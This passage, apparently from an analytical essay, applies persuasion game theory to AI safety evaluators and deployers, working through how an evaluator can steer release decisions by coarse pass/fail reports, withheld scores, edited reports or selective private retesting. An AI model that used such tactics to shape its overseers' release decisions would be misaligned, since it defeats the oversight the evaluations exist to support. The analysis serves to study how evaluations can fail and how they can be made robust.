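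Different weights on harm do matter if even the best test leaves some doubt. If testing can establish only that a model carries a 30% risk, the two parties above disagree about releasing it. The evaluator and the deployer are in conflict only if they would decide differently about some models after seeing the same evidence.

### Publishing the score or only a pass

Suppose the best available test gives each model a risk score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Holding a model back is worth 0 to both the deployer and the evaluator. The deployer's payoff from release is 0.7 minus the score, so if it knew the scores, it would release any model below 0.7. The evaluator is more cautious: its payoff from release is 0.2 minus the score, so it would release only models below 0.2. They disagree about the half of all models that score between 0.2 and 0.7. Without a report, the deployer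 knows only that the average score is 0.5, which is below 0.7, so it releases every model.

If the evaluator publishes the score, the deployer applies its own cutoff of 0.7.

Now suppose the evaluator reports only "pass" for scores below some cutoff *c* and "fail" for the rest. After a "fail", the score is equally likely to be anywhere between *c* and 1, so it averages (1 + *c*)/2. The deployer obeys only if this average is at least 0.7:

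(1 + *c*)/2 ≥ 0.7, or *c* ≥ 0.4.

After a "pass" the average is *c*/2, which is always below 0.7, so the deployer always releases the model. The evaluator would most like a cutoff of 0.2, but the lowest it can get is 0.4, so it chooses that. The deployer now holds back models that score between 0.4 and 0.7, even though it would release them if it saw their scores. It can't tell them apart from the models that score above 0.7, because both groups get a "fail".

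No other protocol does better for this evaluator. The higher a model scores, the more the evaluator gains from holding it back, and the more that model raises the average score of the failed group. So the evaluator fails models from the highest score down, and stops when the group's average has dropped to 0.7. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) give the general rule that the sender gets its preferred cutoff if the receiver will obey it, and otherwise the nearest cutoff that the receiver will obey.

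| Deployer's own cutoff 0.7 | No report | Published score | Pass/fail at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of models released | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Deployer's average payoff | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.2 |
| Evaluator's average payoff | −0.3 | −0.105 | 0 |

The pass/fail report again leaves the deployer with the same payoff as no report. Publishing the score would raise that payoff by 0.045.

The "fail" works only if the evaluator adds no detail to it. Suppose the evaluator also published the exact score of every model above 0.8. The deployer would hold those models back anyway, but the remaining failures would then lie between 0.4 and 0.8 and average 0.6, so the deployer would release them all. An evaluator that wants to steer the deployer therefore has a reason to withhold even its most alarming scores.

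If the deployer's own cutoff is 0.5, the condition for obeying a "fail" becomes (1 + *c*)/2 ≥ 0.5, which holds for every cutoff *c*. The evaluator can therefore use its own cutoff of 0.2. Failed models then average 0.6 and passed models 0.1, and the deployer follows both recommendations. It releases 20% of models, but would release 50% if it saw the scores. This deployer gains from the report, with an average payoff of 0.08, compared with 0 without a report and 0.125 with published scores. The evaluator already gets the decisions it wants, so it has no reason to make the deployer indifferent.

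The evaluator gets its own cutoff if the deployer disagrees with it only moderately, with a cutoff of 0.6 or lower. If the deployer's cutoff *d* is above 0.6, the best cutoff the evaluator can get is 2*d* − 1. It therefore has very little influence over a deployer that disagrees strongly. For example, it can only lower a cutoff of 0.9 to 0.8.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that is more lenient than the deployer. For example, the evaluator might be willing to release at scores below 0.7 and the deployer only at scores below 0.2. The average score given a "pass", *c*/2, must then not exceed 0.2, so the evaluator can raise the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4. If the deployer would release only at scores below 0.01, the evaluator can raise the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.02.

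### A deployer whose threshold is private

Suppose the approval-leaning evaluator in Case A does not know the deployment threshold and thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.1. If it aims for 0.2, it clears 875 models in 1,000, but a strict deployer, whose threshold is 0.1, would release none of them, so the expected release rate is about 44%. If it aims for 0.1, it can clear only about 78 unsafe models along with the 700 safe ones, but either deployer would release them all, so the rate is about 78%. The evaluator therefore aims for 0.1, which gives a deployer whose threshold is 0.2 an average payoff of about 0.39. That deployer would have gained nothing from the report if the evaluator had known its threshold. The evaluator would aim for 0.2 only if the chance of a strict deployer were below one in nine.

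Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015), in an earlier draft of the same paper, ask why a receiver with known preferences would employ such a sender, since the sender offers it no value. They answer that a receiver with private preferences does get useful information. They study a sender who can report on a graded state and does not know the receiver's cutoff. If the possible cutoffs follow a bell curve or most of the other distributions economists use, the sender's best protocol reveals the exact state when it is less favorable to the sender than some threshold, and lumps together all the more favorable states.

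The draft compares this to the rating of financial products, with one broad top grade and several precise lower ones. The top grade gives little information, but it is just good enough to persuade cautious investors to buy. The lower grades are more informative, and only less cautious investors buy at those grades. Similarly, an approval-leaning evaluator serving many deployers would give a plain "pass" to all models below a certain risk and publish detailed scores for the others. An evaluator that publishes detailed reports on bad models and vague ones on good models is therefore not necessarily being candid. Kolotilin and colleagues find that the sender reveals more as its interests move closer to the receiver's and as receivers become harder to persuade.

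An evaluator could ask each deployer for its threshold and tailor the report to it. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the evaluator can achieve just as much by giving every deployer the same report, if the deployer has two actions and both parties' payoffs change in proportion to the state. The result fails if the deployer has more than two actions, so it does not cover a deployer that can also choose a limited release.

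### The deployer's own tests

A deployer that runs its own tests is harder to steer. In Case B, a tenth of models are unsafe, and the caution-leaning evaluator can get the deployer to hold back half of all models. Suppose the deployer also has an in-house test that catches every unsafe model and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 100 unsafe and 180 safe ones and clears 720. The deployer knows that the 720 are safe, so it releases them whatever the evaluator reports. The 280 flagged models have a 100/280, or about 0.36, chance of being unsafe, so the deployer holds them back without any advice. The share held back falls from 50% to 28%, and the evaluator does best by reporting nothing, because revealing anything about the flagged models could only lead the deployer to release some of them. The deployer's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.72.

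In Case A, the same in-house test reduces the evaluator's influence but does not end it. The test clears 560 of the 700 safe models, and the deployer releases these without relying on the evaluator. The test flags the other 440 models, including 140 safe ones. Because the deployer accepts at most one unsafe model for every four safe ones, those 140 can offset only 35 unsafe models. The deployer therefore releases 35 unsafe models in 1,000 instead of 175.

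A weak in-house test may not reduce the evaluator's influence at all. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm gains 0.55 from a good project and loses 1 on a bad one. If the firm has no information of its own, the government can get it to invest in every good project and 55% of the bad ones. If the firm has its own signal that is right 60% of the time, the government can still get it to invest in 55% of the bad ones, because the signal is too weak to change the firm's decision by itself. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the government can get it to invest in only about 16% of them.

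The government in this example can tailor its advice to the firm's signal. A deployer that keeps its in-house results private is better protected. Suppose that in Case B the in-house test flags 60% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. The risk is then about 0.14 after an in-house flag and 0.07 after an in-house "clear", so the deployer would release every model based on this test alone. An evaluator that sees the in-house results can write a separate protocol for each group, flagging four safe models for every unsafe one in both. The deployer then still holds back 500 in 1,000.

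An evaluator that cannot see the result of the deployer's own test needs a single flag that convinces the deployer even when that test comes back clear. Such a flag can cover only about 267 safe models along with the 100 unsafe ones, so the deployer holds back 367. The deployer's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.63 because of its own test, which would have been useless without the evaluator's flag.

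Bergemann and Morris also compare how much different sources of information limit the evaluator. They use an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s, in which one test is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. A more informative in-house test never enlarges the set of outcomes an evaluator can bring about, whatever the decision. If neither of two tests is more informative, there are decisions for which each rules out an outcome the other allows. A deployer choosing between a test that rarely misses unsafe models and one that rarely flags safe ones therefore has to consider whether its evaluator favors or opposes deployment.

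### Several properties at once

A deployer usually wants to know about more than one risk. In Yachbes and Tardos's model of several yes/no properties, the receiver gets one point for each correct guess, and the AI system advising it gets one point each time the receiver guesses "yes". An automated evaluator that wanted a model to appear free of as many dangerous capabilities as possible would have the same incentive as the advising system.

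The AI's reports can raise the receiver's score by no more than 50%, because the two compete for limited points. If the true answer is "no", a guess of "yes" gives the AI a point and a guess of "no" gives the receiver one, so their combined score is at most one. If the true answer is "yes", their combined score is at most two. When the properties are independent, the AI can treat each one as a separate persuasion problem and leave the receiver no gain. Correlations can prevent this, because advice about one property then reveals information about the others.

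In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six properties, the receiver gets 3.1 answers right on average by guessing from the prior alone. If the AI could handle each property separately, it would get 5.8 guesses of "yes", but the correlations between properties limit it to 5. The receiver gains the 0.8 that the AI loses, which raises the receiver's score to 3.9.

The proof of the 50% limit uses a protocol that is always available to the AI. The AI draws a second, fictitious set of answers from the prior and announces both sets without revealing which is real. The receiver considers each set equally likely to be real, so it is willing to guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". This protocol gives the AI enough points that the receiver can never gain more than half the distance between its score without a report and a perfect score. Since the receiver can get at least half the answers right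 from the prior alone, its score can rise by at most 50%. The largest gain anyone has constructed is 26%, in the six-property example, so the true limit lies between 26% and 50%.

These figures are upper limits, and they assume that when several protocols are equally good for the AI, it picks the one that is best for the receiver. The limit is low when the properties are nearly independent. The receiver gains at most 10% if every combination of answers is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence. The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the 50% limit does not apply to a deployer that loses four times as much from an unsafe release as it gains from a safe one.

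### More than one evaluator

When the approval-leaning and caution-leaning evaluators report to the same deployer and each can add to what the other reveals, only full disclosure leaves neither with a reason to add more. If the risk after their reports is above 0 but no higher than 0.2, the deployer releases, and the caution-leaning evaluator would gain by revealing which models at that risk are unsafe. If the risk is above 0.2 but below 1, the deployer holds back, and the approval-leaning evaluator would gain by revealing which are safe. Two approval-leaning evaluators, however, have no reason to correct each other.

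Competition between senders can increase or decrease how much they reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that the effect depends on which tests are available to each sender. They identify the exact condition on those tests under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, whatever their preferences.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who consults several AI systems with different aims, each committed to a rule for how it converses. Its main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs approximately matches the person's own. In its example, a doctor consults diagnostic AIs sponsored by rival drug companies. Each AI's payoff favours its sponsor's drug but also rises if the patient recovers, and the biases towards particular drugs cancel out in the average.

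The risk-score example meets this condition if the deployer's cutoff lies between those of two evaluators. With evaluator cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8, averaging one part of the strict evaluator's payoff with five parts of the lenient one's gives the deployer's payoff, 0.7 minus the score. Either evaluator could publish the scores instead, but in equilibrium neither gains by doing so. Because the deployer's payoff is an average of theirs, the deployer wouldn't gain either, so it already does as well as it would with published scores. If the average matches only to within ε, Collina and colleagues prove that the person making the decision gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned AI would provide. With evaluator cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.2, no average of the two reaches 0.7, so the guarantee no longer applies.

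Collina and colleagues also tested how often the condition might hold for language models. On film ratings, ethical judgements and opinion polls, the best weighted mix of many models' valuations came substantially closer to the target than any single model did. Nobody has run a similar test on evaluation organisations, which may well all be biased in the same direction if the same companies pay them.

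Evaluators can also compete to be chosen. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several senders commit to protocols and the receiver then chooses one sender to deal with. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues reach a similar result for a person who tries several AIs and keeps the best, provided the averaging condition holds. In both models, the party that uses the information makes the choice. If the developer chooses the evaluator but a hospital or bank relies on the report, evaluators compete to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent this kind of shopping around.

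## The case that an evaluator who can edit its report loses its influence

Under its best protocol, the Case B evaluator clears 500 safe models in every 1,000, although it would rather see each of them held back. If it can change a "clear" to a flag after seeing the result, it will do so every time, and a deployer that knows this will stop acting on flags. Sceptics think that most speakers can change their reports in this way and that binding commitments are rare. An evaluator loses all its influence if it can always edit, but may lose none if it can edit only occasionally.

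### Why talk alone cannot move the deployer

The sceptics start from Little's theorem that cheap talk cannot persuade a rational receiver if the sender wants the same action in every state. His proof applies to Case B as follows. If a flag led the deployer to hold back, the risk after a flag would have to be at least 0.2, which is above the prior of 0.1. Posteriors average to the prior, so the risk after a "clear" would have to be below 0.1, and the deployer would release. The evaluator would therefore flag every model. But a flag that every model receives carries no information, so the risk after it would still be 0.1, and the deployer would release despite the flag.

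A better test would not help, because even if the evaluator knows for certain which models are unsafe, the deployer cannot learn this from the report. Both would do better if the evaluator could commit to reporting the results of a perfect test honestly.

### What survives when interests partly agree

The theorem does not apply if the evaluator wants different decisions in different states. An evaluator that gains from a safe release and loses from an unsafe one has no reason to mislead a stricter deployer, so the deployer can believe its report without any commitment. If the evaluator gains even slightly from an unsafe release, it will report every system as safe, and the deployer will ignore its reports. With two states, cheap talk informs the deployer exactly when the evaluator would have chosen a perfect test anyway.

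Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 what happens between these extremes when the state is a matter of degree. In their best-known example, adapted to AI, a model's risk score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The deployer wants the strictness of its safeguards to match the score, and the evaluator has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants them 0.1 stricter. The deployer cannot believe exact scores, because the evaluator would add 0.1 to each if it did. It can believe two broad grades, "low" for scores below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The deployer then sets its safeguards at the average score for the grade, 0.15 or 0.65. At a score of 0.3 the evaluator's ideal is 0.4, halfway between the two, so it prefers "low" below that score and "high" above it. A third grade is impossible with this bias, and a bias of 0.25 or more rules out even two grades.

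If the deployer can only release a model or hold it back, partial agreement between the evaluator and the deployer can make commitment unnecessary. In the earlier pass/fail example, an evaluator without commitment will fail every model above its own cutoff of 0.2. A deployer whose cutoff is 0.6 or lower will hold back the models that fail, so the evaluator needs no commitment. A deployer with a cutoff of 0.7 will ignore the "fail" and release every model, whereas a committed evaluator could persuade that deployer to hold back every model above 0.4.

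A biased evaluator can also be believable about priorities. Little points out that a sender who wants several things can credibly tell the receiver which it wants most. An evaluator that wants every safeguard strengthened might persuade a deployer to start with the biological ones.

### Little's complaint about commitment models

Little doubts that senders can usually bind themselves, and he also asks what general lesson the commitment model teaches. One candidate, that people who can bind themselves do better, was already familiar to game theorists from many other settings. Another, that favourable messages persuade less the more often a sender uses them, also holds in models without commitment. A third is that commitment helps when the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, which roughly means that the payoff jumps once the belief passes some point. He finds this hard to apply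 to real politics. A sender who only wants to be thought well of on average gains nothing from commitment, because commitment cannot change the average belief.

A release decision does have a threshold, so this last point is weaker against AI evaluators that know roughly where the threshold is and what the deployer believes at the start.

He does, however, find commitment plausible in some cases. One is the long-run editorial line of a partisan news outlet, where managers give general guidance and don't dictate each story. Another is a sender who commissions a study whose result the receiver will inevitably see. An outside evaluation could fit the second case, provided nobody can change the result before it reaches the deployer.

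### When editing is possible but not certain

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies cases between full commitment and cheap talk. The sender publicly announces an official protocol. The report follows that protocol with some probability, called the *credibility*. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends whatever report it likes. The receiver sees the report but cannot tell whether the sender chose it. A credibility of 1 is full commitment, and 0 is cheap talk.

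In Case B, an evaluator that gets the chance to edit always flags. Let *c* be the credibility and *f* the share of safe models that the official protocol flags. The protocol still flags every unsafe model. The total share of safe models that end up with a flag is then (1 − *c*) + *c* × *f*, and the deployer obeys a flag only if this share is at most 4/9. Solving for *f* gives

*f* ≤ 1 − 5/(9*c*).

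At a credibility of 0.8, the official false-alarm rate must fall from 4/9 to about 0.31. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator then follows the protocol for 800 and flags 80 unsafe and 220 safe ones. It edits the reports on the other 200 and flags all of them, 20 unsafe and 180 safe. The total is 100 unsafe and 400 safe models, the same as under full commitment, because the evaluator announced a more accurate protocol to offset its later editing.

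This works until *c* falls to 5/9, where the official protocol has to be perfect. Below 5/9, editing alone flags more than 4/9 of the safe models, so no official protocol can make a flag convincing, and the share of models held back drops from 50% to zero.

The same calculation for Case A, where an evaluator that can edit always clears, gives a limit of 5/12:

| Credibility | Case A: unsafe models the official protocol clears | Case A: models released | Case B: safe models the official protocol flags | Case B: models held back |
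| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 87.5% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 87.5% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 87.5% | 7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 87.5% | No protocol works | 0% |
| 0.4 | No protocol works | 0% | No protocol works | 0% |

So both evaluators can keep their influence under a good deal of suspicion, but how much depends heavily on the deployer's losses. A deployer that fears a catastrophe needs to trust an evaluator far more to accept its reassurance than to act on its alarm. If an unsafe release loses 99 times what a safe one gains, the Case A deployer will accept a "clear" only if at most 2.4% of unsafe models receive one, so the approval-leaning evaluator needs a credibility of about 0.976. With the same losses and one model in 200 unsafe, a caution-leaning evaluator needs only about 0.5.

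The overall share of honest reports can also be misleading. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, let credibility vary with the state and show that, for a sender addressing a varied public, credibility is most valuable in the states the sender would like to hide. In Case A, editing does harm only when the model is unsafe, because the evaluator clears every safe model anyway. Suppose the evaluator never alters a report on a safe model but can edit 60% of the reports on unsafe ones. Then 82% of all its reports follow the protocol, yet the deployer is right to ignore every "clear". A client who pressures an evaluator only when the results are bad would be expected to produce this pattern.

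### The capped graph

Lipnowski and colleagues solve the general problem with a variation on the stretched string. The string over the evaluator's payoff graph may slope under full commitment, because the evaluator must sometimes give a report that leads to a worse outcome for it. Under cheap talk the string must be flat, because an evaluator that can choose freely never sends the report that is worse for it. In Case B, every belief below 0.2 gives the evaluator a payoff of 0, so a flat string over the prior of 0.1 must be at height 0.

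With partial credibility, all the reports that the evaluator would send when editing must bring it the same payoff, the highest on offer. Other reports come only from the official protocol and cannot bring more than that, or the evaluator would send them when editing too. The solution therefore caps the payoff graph at this highest payoff and stretches the string over the resulting *capped value function*. In every state, the reports an editing evaluator would choose must also appear at least as often as editing happens. In Case B, the payoff never exceeds 1, so the cap changes nothing, and the limit of 5/9 comes from the frequency requirement.

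The cap matters if the sender's favourite action requires certainty. In an example from the 2019 version, a policymaker wants a firm to invest. A large investment is worth 1 to the policymaker and a very large one is worth 10, but the firm will make the very large one only if it is certain that the economy is good. With full commitment, the policymaker's average payoff is 5. If there is any chance of editing, the firm can never be certain, so it never makes the very large investment and the average payoff drops to 0.75. A deployer that would give a model unrestricted access only if it were certain the model was safe would react in the same way.

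Such a collapse just below full credibility is rare. The paper proves that it can happen only if the receiver must rule out some state completely before taking the sender's favourite action. But sudden drops at lower levels of credibility are common. If the sender would get less than its best possible outcome in some state when the receiver knew the truth, then a drop occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. The sceptics therefore need to show that evaluators' credibility is low, because the main result usually still holds when commitment is only slightly imperfect.

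### When less credibility helps the receiver

A less credible evaluator has to announce a more accurate protocol, but in Case B this doesn't benefit the deployer, whose average payoff is 0.5 at every level of credibility. The deployer holds back the same mixture of models at every credibility from 5/9 to 1, and below 5/9 it releases everything.

The receiver can gain if it has a third option. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4, and no investment earns nothing. The firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, none if it is below 1/4, and a small one in between. The head of state values a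 large investment at 2 and a small one at 1.

With full credibility, the best report is either favourable or unfavourable and is right three times in four. The firm makes a large investment after a favourable report and a small one after an unfavourable report. The head of state gets 1.5 on average, and the firm earns 1/4, the same as without a report.

If the bank's credibility were only 2/3, the firm would not make a large investment based on that report, because the head of state would announce good news whenever possible. The best official report now reveals the truth. The firm hears good news in every good economy and, because of interference, in a third of bad ones, so after good news the economy is good with probability exactly 3/4. After bad news, the firm knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. Its average profit rises to 1/3, and the head of state's payoff falls to 4/3. If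 credibility were any lower, the firm would never make a large investment, and the head of state would get at most 1.

The firm gains because the original report left out information the firm could use. After bad news, the firm was still uncertain enough to make a small investment. With the more accurate report, it knows when not to invest at all. In Case B, a "clear" already proves that the model is safe, so distrust cannot elicit any more information. A deployer that can choose between full release, limited release and no release is more like the firm and might gain from moderate distrust.

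But distrust can also hurt receivers with many options. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) shows that in Crawford and Sobel's example, both the sender and the receiver can do strictly better when the sender moves from cheap talk to partial commitment, and better still with full commitment.

### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

Defenders of the commitment model often reply that an evaluator has a reason not to edit its report, because if the deployer catches it, nobody will listen to its next one. Best and Quigley (2017) test this reply in *Persuasion for the Long Run* with a seller who faces a series of one-time customers. A third of the products are high-quality, and customers buy only if a product is at least as likely to be high-quality as low-quality. A seller who could commit would recommend every high-quality product and half of the low-quality ones,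 and would make a sale two times out of three.

Suppose instead that customers read public reviews and ignore the seller for a while after a bad one. This stops him from recommending everything only if each false recommendation loses him as much in future sales as it earns today. His false recommendations therefore gain him nothing overall, and his average payoff is the equivalent of one sale in three, the same as if he were always honest. If reviews are sometimes wrong, he also loses sales after some honest recommendations. When reviews are right 90% of the time, his average payoff falls to about 0.30.

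Best and Quigley prove that a full public record can replace commitment only if feedback is perfect and the best protocol always gives the same report in the same state. The protocols in Case A and Case B fail the second condition because they clear some unsafe models and flag others, or flag some safe models and clear others. With a full and accurate record, the Case B evaluator would get the equivalent of 10% of models held back, the same as with a perfect test, instead of 50%.

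A less detailed record works better. Best and Quigley imagine a review site that shows only a "good" or "bad" rating, checks the sender's record statistically after many reports, and keeps customers from knowing when the next check will happen. A sender who lies at the agreed rate nearly always passes, so he is rarely punished. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that such coarse summaries can support the full commitment outcome without loss.

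An opportunistic evaluator also has a reason to keep its word if the deployer thinks it might be the sort that always does. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) note in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* that such a reputation can give an extremely patient institution the value of legal commitment, if its audience considers a rich enough set of possible characters.

These arguments depend on someone finding out whether past reports were right, which is often doubtful for AI evaluators. Customers learn the quality of what they buy, but a deployer that holds a model back never learns whether it would have been safe, so all 400 false alarms in Case B could go undiscovered. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers never abandon the sender's best protocol if the sender's preferred action reveals nothing about the state. This helps an evaluator that keeps to its protocol, but the same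 lack of evidence would also protect one that doesn't.

Case A is somewhat better, because an unsafe model that the deployer releases may do visible harm. But the harm may not appear for years, or nobody may trace it back to the model. Some findings are easy to check, such as SecureBio's report that a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing certain requests, which OpenAI could verify on its own model. A judgement that a model would not help anyone cause a catastrophe is much harder to check.

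If nobody can check the judgement, concern for reputation may even make reports worse. Little observes that speakers who want to seem competent tend to say what their audience already believes. An evaluator that wants to be taken seriously might then confirm the deployer's expectations.

The deployer also usually deals with the evaluator more than once. *Information Bargaining* (2025) considers a long-lived receiver that temporarily refuses to cooperate to pressure the sender to be more honest. It treats repeated persuasion as a negotiation over the protocol and concludes that senders still need explicit commitment devices, because repetition does not let them move first.

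### Counting the flags

The deployer may be able to constrain the evaluator without ever learning whether a report was right. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that the receiver cannot see how the sender produces its messages but can see how often each one occurs, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. The sender can then depart from its protocol only in ways that leave these frequencies unchanged. In Case B, an evaluator that has promised to flag half of all models can change which models it flags but not how many.

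A sender that cares only about the receiver's action gains nothing from such a swap. Lin and Liu conclude that this sender has no reason to depart from any protocol whose recommendations the receiver would follow, including the best one under full commitment. The evaluators in Cases A and B have no influence through talk alone, but they would have as much as under full commitment if the deployer could observe how often they make each recommendation overall.

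The evaluator keeps its influence here because it is indifferent to which models it flags. It has no reason to swap flagged models for others, but it also has no reason to flag the right ones. If testing takes any time or effort, the evaluator would do better to skip the tests and flag half of the models at random. Lin and Liu's model does not include this possibility. A stake in being right would give the evaluator a reason to follow the protocol if it outweighed the burden of testing, and such a stake may still be too small to change which protocol the evaluator announces.

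Two of Lin and Liu's examples show how much the direction of a small preference matters. A school wants all its students hired, but especially the able ones. It would lose by passing weak students in place of strong ones, so it can still use the protocol it would choose under full commitment. A used-car dealer wants to sell every car but would rather keep a good one if a car has to stay unsold. The dealer would gain by failing good cars and passing the same number of bad ones, and because buyers expect this, they buy nothing.

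An evaluator would be in the dealer's position if it earned more from clearing unsafe models than safe ones, perhaps because the riskiest models were also the most profitable. In Case A it could flag 125 safe models instead of the 125 unsafe ones. It would still clear 875 models in 1,000, but these would include all 300 unsafe ones, and the probability that a cleared model was unsafe would be 0.34.

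*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows how a deployer could enforce the frequencies over time. The deployer divides the reports into long blocks and sets a quota for each message within a block. In Case B, it would act on at most 50 flags in a block of 100 and treat any further flag as a "clear", so extra flags would gain the evaluator nothing. As the blocks get longer, the payoff of an evaluator that cares only about the deployer's action approaches its commitment payoff, even though the deployer never learns the state and the evaluator never learns what the deployer did.

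Jain contrasts this with work by Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos, who find that such a sender does no better with repetition than with one-off cheap talk. They require the receiver to act in its own interest after every report. Jain allows small departures from that rule, and the quotas don't work without them. Near the end of a block, the deployer may have to hold back a model it believes is safe because the quota of "clears" has run out.

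Both methods also need many reports. Suppose an evaluator reports on six frontier models a year and, in Case B, turns two in five of its "clear" results into flags. It then flags 70% of models instead of 50%, and the risk after a flag falls to 0.14, too low to justify holding the model back. If the deployer stopped trusting the evaluator after five or more flags in a year, it would wrongly reject an honest evaluator in about 11% of years and miss a dishonest one in 58%. To cut both error rates to 5%, the deployer would need roughly 60 reports, or ten years' worth.

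Both the models and the tests would change over ten years, but the calculation assumes that a tenth of models are unsafe throughout. If that share rose, an honest evaluator would also flag more models each year, and the deployer could not tell from the count whether the evaluator had started editing its reports or the models had become more dangerous.

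## The case that private testing and selective reporting undo the commitment

An evaluator can undermine its own protocol without altering any report. It can run the announced test and publish the true result, then test again in private and publish the new result only if it helps. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that a deployer's suspicion of such testing can reduce the evaluator's influence. Whether it does so depends on the deployer's options and on how well the deployer can guess the number of private tests.

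In their model, the evaluator publicly commits to a first test, and both parties see the result. The evaluator then learns how many more tests it can run, but the deployer does not. It runs them one at a time and publishes whichever results it likes, along with the designs of the tests behind them. The evaluator cannot forge a result, but the deployer cannot tell an evaluator that ran no further tests from one that ran three and hid them all. The evaluator cares only about the deployer's decision, as in Cases A and B.

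The paper's motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. According to the paper, outright falsification is less common than hiding or delaying results, and usually brings harsher penalties.

### A staged release

Dai and colleagues' main example has three actions. As an illustration, these could be holding a model back, a limited release and a full release. The evaluator gets 0 if the deployer holds the model back, 2 for a limited release and 3 for a full one. The deployer holds the model back if its probability of being safe is below 1/3, releases it fully if that probability is above 2/3, and chooses a limited release in between. A deployer would behave this way if a limited release brought it +2 for a safe model and −1 for an unsafe one, and a full release brought +3 and −3.

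Suppose that only 200 of 1,000 models are safe. A perfect test leads to 200 full releases and gives the evaluator an average payoff of 0.6. The evaluator's best protocol recommends a limited release for all 200 safe models and 400 of the unsafe ones. A third of these 600 models are safe, which is just enough for the deployer to agree, so the evaluator's average payoff is 600 × 2 / 1,000 = 1.2. Recommending full releases instead would yield at most 0.9, because the deployer would accept only 100 unsafe models alongside the 200 safe ones.

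Suppose that half of the time the evaluator can also run one private test that reveals whether the model is safe. Of the 600 models recommended for limited release, it can retest 300, including 100 safe ones. It publishes the proof for those 100 and gets a full release for each. It stays silent about the 200 unsafe ones and has nothing to add about the 300 it could not retest, so the deployer hears nothing more about 500 models. Only 100 of these are safe, which is a fifth rather than the third the deployer needs, so it holds all 500 back. The evaluator's average payoff drops to 0.3, which is worse than with a perfect test.

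The evaluator can recover most of the loss by announcing a stricter first test. A formula in the paper puts its best possible payoff here at 1.05, which it can reach with a first test that clears the 200 safe models and only 250 unsafe ones. When it can retest, it uses a private test that passes every safe model and 40% of the remaining unsafe ones. It publishes the passes, which cover 100 safe and 50 unsafe models, and the deployer releases those fully. The models it stays silent about are then 100 safe and 200 unsafe, again just good enough for a limited release. The deployer gains 0.15 on average, compared with nothing under the evaluator's best protocol with full commitment.

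### Credible beliefs

Dai and colleagues trace the problem to the beliefs the best protocol produces. They call a belief *credible* if the evaluator could not gain by revealing any state the belief still allows. This is unrelated to the credibility of a report. In the staged release, a belief of 1/3 is not credible, because the evaluator gets 2 at that belief but would get 3 by proving the model is safe. A belief of 0 is credible because the only possible state is "unsafe", and revealing it changes nothing. Beliefs of 2/3 and above are credible because the evaluator already has the full release it wants.

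Their first theorem covers decisions in which the evaluator always prefers a higher action and the deployer gains more from higher actions in better states. If the best protocol produces only credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives the evaluator its commitment payoff, whatever the deployer thinks about the number of private tests. If the protocol produces even one belief that is not credible, then for some range of the deployer's opinions about that number, every equilibrium gives the evaluator less.

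Kamenica and Gentzkow argued that an evaluator using its best protocol never wants to show more evidence. That holds if the evaluator must publish whatever it finds. In the staged release, the evaluator already has a payoff of 2 at a belief of 1/3. A revealing test at that belief would give it an average of 1 if it had to publish every result, but 2.33 if it could hide the bad results and the deployer suspected nothing.

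### Why the deployer has to be unsure

Private testing does no damage if the deployer knows exactly how many private tests the evaluator can run. If the number is three, the evaluator can run three worthless tests, equivalent to tossing a coin, and publish all three results. The deployer then knows that nothing is hidden. Dai and colleagues prove that the evaluator gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium in this case. Their formula shows how the loss in the staged release depends on the deployer's uncertainty:

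| Chance that one private test is possible | Evaluator's best average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.05 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1.20 |

The evaluator loses at most 0.2 here, which is a third of what commitment gains it over a perfect test. With other payoffs, the loss can approach the whole gain.

It is also harder for the evaluator to get close to its commitment payoff when the number of tests it can run has more possible values. An evaluator that can run one more test than another can copy the other's strategy, add a revealing test at the end and publish that result only if it helps. In the staged release, if the evaluator were close to its commitment payoff, each additional test would raise its payoff by at least a fixed amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, the payoff would have to exceed 3, which is impossible.

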